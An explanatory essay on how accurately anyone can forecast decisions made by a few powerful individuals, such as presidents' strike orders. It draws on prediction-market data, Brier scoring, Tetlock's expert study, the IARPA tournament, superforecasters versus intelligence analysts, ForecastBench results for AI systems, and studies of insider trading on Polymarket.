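# How accurately can anyone forecast decisions that rest on a few powerful individuals?

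## Which decisions rest on a few people, and how is a forecast of one scored?

Political forecasters put probabilities on public events before they happen. Some of those events depend on the choice of one person or a handful of people (the deciders): a president signs or vetoes a bill, a prime minister orders an attack or holds off, a company's board fires its chief executive. Much of AI governance has this form, since a few company heads and heads of state hold most of the power over AI. Before an election, pollsters can ask some of the millions of voters what they plan to do, but nobody can poll a president about a coming decision.

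Many decisions fall between those extremes. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) sorts political questions by who settles the outcome. It covers all 22,185 that closed on the betting exchange Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The public settled 5,681 of them, mostly elections. Another 8,957 depended on one politician acting personally, for instance by using a given word in a speech. Groups acting for an institution, such as an army, a cabinet, a court or a central bank, settled the remaining 7,547.

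A president's order for an air strike counts as an institutional decision, even though nobody else can give the order. Advisers debate the strike, planners prepare it and crews carry it out, so many people can know about it in advance, whereas a president who ad-libs a word may have told no one. The Collective made this distinction to look for insider trading, and large bets on unlikely outcomes did win more often where a group decided than where one person did. The distinction is crude because the Collective classified decisions by topic, so every court ruling and every appointment counts as a group decision, however much one person dominated it.

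Four separate things can be missing from a forecaster's picture of such a decision, and different evidence bears on each.

One thing to forecast is who will hold the power. Anyone forecasting the policy of Israel's next prime minister in October 2026 first had to predict who that would be. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that prediction-market traders apparently got the name wrong and still could not agree on it three days after the polls closed.

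The odds also depend on which of a leader's options the question covers. In July 2026 Donald Trump talked about strikes on Iran larger than those of Operation Epic Fury, the earlier American campaign, according to Axios' *Trump "close" to decision on "massive attack" on Iran* (2026). The question "Will the United States strike Iran?" covers both strikes on that scale and a single missile, which have very different odds.

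A forecaster may know a decision-maker's options without knowing what that person wants. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, gives the example of Saddam Hussein in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. American intelligence agencies treated Iraq's weapons as a matter of technical detail. If they had asked what Saddam wanted, they might have considered whether he feared his local enemies more than Washington and was boasting of weapons he did not have.

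Last comes timing. On the evening of 19 June 2025 in Washington, Bloomberg's *Trump Set to Decide Within Two Weeks Whether to Strike Iran* (2025) carried the president's message that he would make up his mind within a fortnight. The bombs fell less than two days later. Prices show how much traders discount for this. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that a "yes" cost 43 cents on average when the window was longer than a week, 25 cents for windows of two to seven days and 10 cents for a single named day. (Some forecasters handle timing with a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet.)

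### Deciders who have not decided

Often neither the forecaster nor the decider knows what the decision will be, although the discussion so far has assumed that the decider does. Treverton distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle because the answer existed and a good enough satellite could find it. A mystery has no answer yet because the answer depends on events that have not happened.

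Three days before the June 2025 strike, reporters asked Trump whether he would attack the Iranian nuclear site at Fordow. "I like to make the final decision one second before it's due," he replied (Michigan Public, *Trump says 'nobody knows' what he'll do*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal had reported that he told aides he had approved attack plans (Al-Monitor, 2025). If both accounts are right, a spy could have stolen the plans but not the final decision, which he hadn't yet made.

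Something similar happened in May 2026, when Trump announced that he was suspending attacks on Iran and said he had been "an hour away" from ordering them. US officials said in Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026) that he had never decided to strike. PBS reported that when he did turn away from a large operation that year, a Saturday phone call with the Saudi crown prince played an important part. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what Trump was thinking on the Friday would have missed the effect of that call.

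Bobby W. (2019), a CIA analyst, argues in *The Limits of Prediction* that intelligence analysis has a basic limit because the people under study often do not know what they will do. The essay describes a senior colleague who said that even sitting in on a foreign cabinet meeting would not tell him what the country would do next.

A leader planning a surprise would also say "I haven't decided." The June 2025 operation relied on decoy bombers, and two weeks of public hesitation would have helped to hide the plan. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a puzzle, where the leader has decided but is hiding it, from a mystery, where the leader hasn't decided yet. A forecaster can still put a probability on a mystery, but 50% may be the best that anyone can do, including insiders.

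### Prices, base rates and lead times

One standard form of forecast for these decisions is the prediction market, an exchange where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 10 cents, anyone who thinks the true chance is above 10% has a reason to buy. Buying pushes the price up, so the price works as a rough probability. The two big exchanges are Polymarket and Kalshi.

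A superforecaster is someone researchers selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, where entrants put probabilities on many questions and the organisers score their forecasts. According to Bobby W.'s summary of their work, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters tend to be quick at spotting patterns, undogmatic and keen to improve, and that training helps people forecast better.

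Traders and superforecasters can both start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. By May 2026 Trump had repeatedly threatened Iran during the ceasefire without following through, and a forecaster who counted only those threats would have put the chance of an attack very low. Including June 2025, when he did attack, would have raised the estimate. Base rates also do badly at turning points. A panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 to study the agency's worst surprises blamed, among other things, a "prejudice toward continuity".

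Lead time is the gap between the forecast and the decision, and an accuracy figure means little without it. For the magazine Asterisk (2026), a forecasting entrepreneur who had built Google's internal prediction market scored prices at 7, 30 and 90 days before each question settled. The choice of lead time can change which method looks more accurate. According to the New York Times analysis in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, and became more accurate than those forecasts only as election day approached and the polls became outdated.

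### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A single forecast scores as follows.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
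| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster can't improve the expected score by stating any other number.

The second term does not depend on the forecast. It is about 0.05 for an event with a true chance of 5%, and 0.25 for a toss-up. Someone who perfectly forecasts the choices of undecided presidents will therefore score worse than someone who does a mediocre job on events that are nearly certain. This is why Asterisk warns against comparing scores across platforms whose questions differ in difficulty.

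Calibration is a separate property. Of all the events a forecaster put at 70%, about 70% should happen. If 85% of them happen, the forecaster is underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. Someone who answers "30%" to every question, in a set where 30% of the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished any case from another. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who can sort the same events into likely and unlikely ones gets a lower score.

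### A 95% favourite loses

On 11 August 2026, Wisconsin's Democrats chose their candidate for governor. At the start of the day, Francesca Hong, a socialist member of the state assembly, had about a 95% chance of winning on Kalshi and 96% on Polymarket. David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, beat her by 39.81% to 39.34%, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley Upsets Hong* (2026).

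Kalshi's founders defended the price. Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%," and Tarek Mansour, the chief executive, pointed out that a 95% favourite should lose about one time in 20 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Their logic is correct, because a forecaster whose 95% favourites never lost would be badly calibrated.

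The miss still carries some information. An upset has a 5% chance if Kalshi's 95% favourites really win 95% of the time, and a 25% chance if they win only 75% of the time, so seeing one shifts the odds fivefold towards the 75% figure. Someone who began at ten to one in favour of the 95% figure should still favour it, but only at two to one.

The election-day price, from within hours of the vote, gets a very poor Brier score of 0.90. The market had done better about a month earlier, when Kalshi had Hong at 49%, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets Favor Hong in Wisconsin Governor Primary*. That forecast scores 0.24.

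Given what people knew at the time, 95% was probably too high. The last poll in Marquette Law School's *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (2026), from late July, had Hong at 38% and Crowley at 7%, with 34% undecided. It was nearly exact about Hong, who got 39.3%, but it could not show where the undecided voters would go, and they went overwhelmingly to Crowley. Later surveys picked up only a little of the swing, according to Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why* (2026), and two had Hong about 20 points ahead. In Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026), Josh Marshall argues that the prices merely echoed the polls, and cites how wildly they swung on election night once the polls had failed. That seems at least half right. Traders could see how many voters were undecided and still priced the result as nearly certain.

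Even this election, at the public end of the spectrum, depended partly on a few personal choices. Three candidates dropped out in the last month, Crowley re-entered after quitting, and the sitting governor, Tony Evers, endorsed him very late. More than a third of Democratic primary voters in the Marquette poll had said such an endorsement would make them more likely to back Crowley.

### How many misses are too many?

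A single loss by a favourite with a 95% chance can be explained as the expected one in 20, but repeated losses are harder to explain that way. If 20 independent favourites each have a 95% chance of winning, there is a 64% chance that at least one will lose. The chance that four or more will lose is less than 2%, so that many losses would suggest the market was overconfident.

Critics of prediction markets cite favourites who lost in 2026. Favourites priced at up to 90% lost in Brazil and Serbia, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Political Wire. Grigera Naón adds two American candidates whom markets had at about 75%, Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles and Thomas Massie in Kentucky. But both critics and defenders of the markets need the full record, including the favourites who won. If traders priced 30 favourites at 90% that year, three losses is the number those prices imply.

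For rare events, even the full record is short. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it takes to show that a forecaster is good. Someone who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. If the true probability of an outcome is 89%, it would take 2,588 years to distinguish a forecaster who says 89% from one who says 85%.

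Berry (2024) disputes this in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that a variety of statistical methods can evaluate these forecasts in reasonable time and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably informative. Elections produce vote shares, so a forecaster who expected a close race in Wisconsin but picked the wrong winner can show how close the forecast was, while a decision by one person usually produces only a yes or a no. The closest thing to a margin in May 2026 was Trump's "an hour away" remark, which his own officials contradicted.

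Asking more questions about the same decider helps less than it seems to. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a measured accuracy rate, for N results in each of T elections, as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same election. More questions shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. They had American states in mind, but the algebra carries over to 50 questions about one president in one month, since a forecaster who misreads the president will miss many of them together. If ρ were 0.3, those 50 questions would hold about as much information as three independent ones.

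The remaining option is to pool decisions made by many different people. Asterisk's analysis had 5,703 resolved markets, enough to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Applying the result to one president's next veto means assuming that this president is about as predictable as everyone else in the pool, and a single term may not include enough vetoes to test that assumption.

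## How good are pundits, superforecasters and AI systems at political forecasting?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later studied superforecasters, spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions. He recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Some questions fell inside an expert's own field and some outside it. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government strengthening its position at the next election, keeping it or losing it, and the expert rated the likelihood of each, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Some accounts give a total of about 28,000 predictions, roughly a third of the larger figure, probably because they count the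 three ratings for a question as one prediction.

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed them all. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that when Tetlock sorted outcomes into "better", "same" and "worse", the experts frequently did worse than someone who gave each a one-in-three chance. The experts barely outperformed well-informed non-experts, if at all. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of The Economist.

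Some experts forecast better than others, and their style of thinking predicted which ones. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained events with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many ideas and were willing to say "maybe". The foxes narrowly beat random guessing and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, but the hedgehogs did worse than both. A hedgehog who believed that Trump always backs down would have been wrong about Iran in June 2025 and right in May 2026.

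Tetlock argues that hedgehogs make better television, so the forecasts that reach the largest audience may be worse than the average in his study. These forecasts are also hard to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. A pundit who says only that can also claim afterwards that the event almost happened or is still on its way. By contrast, a pundit in a clip in WNYC's *The Guessing Game* was clearly wrong to announce that Andrew Card would be the next Treasury Secretary, because George W. Bush chose Henry Paulson.

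Tetlock's study probably understates what experts can do. He had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so their accuracy had no consequences for them. Each expert also worked alone.

### The tournament of 2011–2015

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then set up a contest to find out how accurate forecasts could get. Five university-based teams competed from 2011 to 2015 on about 500 questions, on topics including the price of Brent crude oil, Chinese-Japanese clashes in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers, whom it paid in gift certificates. Its questions stayed open for a median of 82 days, and the middle half stayed open for between 40 and 153 days (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction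 Systems*).

Tetlock and colleagues report that in the project's first two years, its best methods beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. The project's combined forecast was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often simply predicting no change would have been right.

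Accuracy depended heavily on lead time. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open at least a month. For yes-or-no questions, which were most of the total, halving the second-year figures converts them to the previous section's scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

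| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone did barely better than answering 50% to everything. The superforecasters were already about as accurate that week as the untrained people were in the last week, and questions lasted about three months on average. People chose which questions to answer, which may explain some of the superforecasters' lead, but the lead remained when Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question.

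Very confident early forecasts deserve suspicion. When forecasters said 100% during the first fifth of a question's life, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters' failure to update. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while other forecasters in the second year made about 1.5.

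### Training, teams and statistics

The project assigned most volunteers to their conditions at random, so it could measure what each ingredient added. Training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for comparable past cases, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence, and it improved accuracy by about 10%. Working with others, in a team or a market, added roughly another 10% over working alone. Team members shared articles and argued about their reasons. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the lead over the other research groups. (These percentages have different baselines, so they don't add up to a total.)

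The project also named the top 2% of each year's forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average the next year, as they should have if their success had been luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants, reports that people who knew more about politics tended to forecast better.

The largest measured gain, 35% over a plain average, came from the statistics used to combine the forecasts. The algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result away from 50%. If the combined probability is p, the adjusted one is

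pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the value for the ordinary teams in the final season, an average forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The usual argument for this adjustment is that forecasters hold different evidence. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined reasons should support a higher probability. That argument weakens when one person will make the decision and the forecasters are all reading the same few news reports. Moving the average further from 50% would then add confidence without any new information.

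The project ran play-money prediction markets alongside these polls. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared the two in a randomised test with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities, but team polls with the full statistical treatment were more accurate than the market. Their advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions, and in the last few weeks the polls and the market were about equally accurate.

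Who made the forecasts mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. For the final season's 136 questions, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared small groups of superforecasters with ordinary crowds three times as large. The superforecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) were 20% lower in markets and 23% lower in polls. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the best algorithm for combining the ordinary crowd's forecasts by 15%.

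### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeats the claim, and Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues still wrote in 2024 that elite forecasters had been more accurate than analysts with classified access. If true, this would be very relevant to decisions held by a few people, because outside forecasters lack secret knowledge of a leader's intentions.

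From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network, where about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. They traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared that market with the Good Judgment Project, but on only 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

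Tim Oliver, who checked the data, says that method pooled forecasts from thousands of regular forecasters and several dozen superforecasters. Two executives at Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, agree in Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler's *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that nobody has compared superforecasters directly with the analysts. They add that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius published, and that they don't know where the newspaper figure came from.

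Perhaps most of the 34.7% came from the statistical method used to combine the forecasts, judging by *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the consultancy Arb. The project's own prediction market, full of outsiders, did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse. The outsiders pulled well ahead only when the project's algorithm combined their forecasts, and nobody applied a similar algorithm to the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

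Superforecasters might still have beaten the analysts in a fair contest. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that, in the following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was statistically tied with the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. The same market scored 20% better than one for ordinary forecasters. If ordinary outsiders roughly matched the analysts, superforecasters trading in a market might have outscored the analysts by about 20%. But this is a guess, because it combines results from two different years and two sets of questions.

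It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. A commenter on Arb's review who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Access to intercepts wouldn't help much with forecasting the rouble, though it might help a great deal with judging whether a general has received an order to attack. An average over 139 mixed questions doesn't separate these two kinds of question.

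Researchers disagree about whether the analysts' prediction market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, concluded that it was. The reports rarely gave numbers, so they had five other analysts read each report and estimate the probabilities it seemed to imply. Mandel (2019), in *Too Soon to Tell*, objects that the readers' own forecasting ability may explain the result. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. A correlation across only five readers is weak evidence, but it is enough to make the comparison doubtful.

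### No breakdown by type of decision

Neither the tournament nor Tetlock's earlier study appears to have a published breakdown of accuracy for leaders leaving office, appointments or military orders. This limits what anyone can infer from them about decisions held by a few people. A superforecaster's excellent average might come mostly from questions about oil prices and elections, with mediocre results on what presidents choose to do, or the reverse could equally be true.

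The question titles don't settle the matter. One of the first asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before 2012. That covers a personal choice, a public vote and a vote in parliament, and a forecaster could get it right by understanding any of them. Another, which *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* dates to September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year. That same month, Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev announced that they would swap jobs, and Putin said they had agreed on it years before. So although the question looks like one about an election, it was a puzzle in Treverton's terms, because the two men already had the answer.

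Mellers and colleagues describe one failure. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, and did slightly worse than untrained people working alone. Nobody could have foreseen what one fisherman would do, and the base rate was still the right place to start.

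The project's forecasts are public, so someone could produce the missing breakdown by sorting the questions according to who settled the outcome, much as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective did for Polymarket. The result would be imprecise, though. The superforecasters' polls averaged 0.078 on the halved scale, but scores varied widely between questions. If a tenth of the four seasons' 482 resolved questions, or 48, depended on one leader's choice, the margin of error for those 48 would be about 0.043 either way. Superforecasters could be 50% worse at predicting leaders' choices than at predicting everything else, and the data might not show it.

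### AI systems draw level

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from templates and sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The other half comes from "market" questions that the institute takes from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket.

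In April 2026 superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems, with a Brier score of roughly 0.039 on market questions against 0.059 for the best system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

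The institute says that the 95% confidence intervals of many systems overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI victory. It reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values are 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results shows a real difference or proves equality, and the xAI and Google DeepMind entries could still be somewhat behind.

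Good Judgment has several objections, and a commercial reason to raise them. Its main objection in April was that many of the questions were about a share price, a temperature or an interest rate on a given date, where an AI system can look up years of data. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new situations with little data. It says some of the market questions are really data questions too, such as the number of casualties in a war already under way. In the July result, an AI system leads on the market questions as well, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

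The superforecasters' results are also old, coming from one set of questions answered in mid-2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts for difficulty to compare the two. It accepts that this grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The 2024 group were probably below their best because they worked under time pressure and not in teams. Many AI systems also get many attempts, and one survey respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

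Copying market prices may be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use AI systems to forecast a leader's decision. When ForecastBench's managers gave the older model GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices. A system can score well by copying good prices, but that doesn't help with a decision that nobody is betting on.

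ForecastBench contains some questions about decisions that a few people control. Good Judgment lists the European Central Bank's interest rates, which a committee sets, among the dataset questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the four platforms that supply market questions, has asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by 31 March 2023, whether Iran would announce that it was leaving the nuclear deal before 2025, and whether Putin would stop being president before May 2024. But the leaderboard combines all market questions into one score, so it doesn't show whether AI systems match superforecasters on decisions of this kind.

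The scores also suggest that most of the market questions were fairly easy. A forecaster who knew the true odds would average 0.039 on events with about a 4% chance of happening, although the adjustment for difficulty makes that comparison rough. Many questions about leaders are easy in this way when the deadline is close. A system that gave Putin a 1% chance of losing the presidency before May 2024 would have scored 0.0001 without knowing anything about his plans.

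## What does a market price say about a decision that a few people control?

An AI system that copies market prices also copies their errors. Anyone who relies on such a system, or on the prices themselves, needs to know how often 70-cent contracts pay out.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. In politics, favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders won less often, which means traders were underconfident.

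### Correcting a political price

Le converts a price p into a corrected probability p* with this formula:

ln(p* / (1 − p*)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

If prices are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. The intercept a allows for a general lean towards "yes" or "no". The slope b is above 1 when prices are too close to 50%, and below 1 when they are too extreme. With a at zero, this is the formula the Good Judgment Project used to push its combined forecasts away from 50%.

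For political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.83 between two days and a month before the contract closed. A price of 70 cents then corresponds to

0.70^1.83 / (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) ≈ 0.83

or about 83%, and a price of 10 cents corresponds to about 2%. Both figures assume that a is zero, and Le tells users to put the real intercept back in where it isn't. On the same assumption, the correction varies with lead time as follows.

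| Time before the contract closed | Slope for politics | Chance implied by a 70-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 76% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 0.93 | 69% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.48 | 78% |
| 2 days to 1 month | 1.83 | 83% |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 81% |

On Polymarket the average slope for politics was lower, at 1.45, which would turn 70 cents into 77%.

Political contracts had the best Brier score (0.119) of the six categories Le studied on Kalshi, but the worst calibration. Traders were good at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but priced both too close to 50%. Correcting the miscalibration perfectly would have improved the score to 0.095. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides may keep prices near the middle, but the data don't establish the cause. Fees probably aren't the cause, since they averaged a little over a cent per contract and were similar in categories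 with good calibration.

This correction may not hold for a contract on a president's next decision, because Le's politics category mixes elections with executive decisions, and the slopes differ a lot within it. For contracts on the Electoral College, they ran from 1.53 to 2.87, depending on lead time. For contracts about the Trump administration, the closest group Le has to executive decisions, they ran from 0.54 to 1.64. Across that second range, a 70-cent price could mean anything from 61% to 80%, so the price might need correcting in either direction.

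The figure of 353 million trades also overstates the size of the sample. Kalshi's political contracts cover only about 850 separate events, and trades on the same event are right or wrong together. When Le allowed for this kind of overlap, roughly half the variation in slopes between categories, lead times and trade sizes turned out to be noise. A forecaster who uses 1.83 on a presidential decision is probably applying a result about elections.

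Le found that prices in Kalshi's political markets were further off when the bets were large. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Standard theory predicts the opposite, that large trades carry private information and make prices more accurate. On Polymarket, the difference could easily be chance. Most big political bettors on Kalshi apparently had no special knowledge, though the average could hide a few who did.

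### Longshot bets that win too often

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for those few on Polymarket. People trade there through "wallets", accounts that carry no verified name but whose activity anyone can watch on a public blockchain. The Collective counted a bet as a longshot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 longshot bets across the whole exchange, 14% won, and the share was higher in political markets.

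| Who settled the outcome | Longshot bets | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| A group or institution | 8,658 | 27.6% |
| The public | 11,438 | 23.5% |
| One politician acting personally | 422 | 14.7% |

The gap between groups and the public is small, and none of these rates proves anything by itself, because bets bought at an average of 28 cents should win about 28% of the time. Results from 2024 also inflate the public figure, since markets underrated Donald Trump's chances that year and many longshot bets on him paid off.

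Military markets, which the Collective classifies under groups, are much harder to explain. Longshot bets there, priced at 35 cents or less, won 51.8% of the time, but accurate prices would imply a win rate of at most 35%. The prices may have been badly wrong, some bettors may have had information that the prices didn't reflect, or both. Luck is also possible because the bets aren't independent. A single air strike can make longshot bets on several contracts win at once, so a few surprise attacks could account for much of the 51.8%.

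The Collective suggests that the win rate for individual politicians is low because outsiders have little to go on and because even an insider may not be able to predict a personal choice. That would fit a mystery, where the decision doesn't exist yet. But the category covers politicians' speeches, public appearances and business dealings, not their orders and appointments. Speech markets alone had a win rate of 23.6%, almost the same as election markets, so the low figure must come from appearances and business dealings. It is very weak evidence about whether a president's aides can predict the president.

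The Collective also looked at how success was spread among wallets. If a whole market is wrong, many people should profit from it. In markets that a group settled, 18% of the wallets making longshot bets won at least nine in ten of them, compared with 11% in markets that the public settled. A wallet that made one lucky bet counts as perfect, so the 11% is a useful baseline, and the extra seven points may reflect something other than luck.

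Small committees outside government can leak too. Officials of the Nobel Peace Prize investigated bets from the hours before they announced the 2025 winner.

### How much of this is inside information?

Two law professors have tried to put a total on it. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market on five signals:

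- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profitability
- how soon before the event the trader made it
- how one-sided the trading was

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit.

The win rate is less impressive than it looks, because profit is one of the five signals used for selection. If 1,000 people bet on coin tosses and someone selects only the profitable bets, those bets will have a 100% win rate, although nobody knew how the coins would land. The effect is weaker when profit is only one signal in five, but it still raises the win rate. Mitts and Ofir report that the win rate beats chance by more than 60 standard deviations in a test that shuffles the data. Shuffling removes the problem only if the test repeats the whole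 selection, including the profit signal, on each shuffled dataset. A win rate also means little without the prices, since someone who buys only 70-cent favourites should win about 70% of the time.

The $143 million averages about $680 per flagged pair. Some of the flagged traders made hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most of the rest must have made very little, which is not what one would expect from people trading on a state secret. Mitts and Ofir call their total "almost certainly a lower bound" because the screen excludes positions under $500 and misses people who bet small to avoid attention. That would follow if all the flagged bets were made on inside information, but false alarms inflate the total.

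"Informed" is also a broad term. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts counts people who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election as informed traders, because no one else had their results. He also stresses that the analysis is a statistical screen, which can't show that any particular person obtained information improperly. So the $143 million includes both good forecasting and leaks, in unknown proportions.

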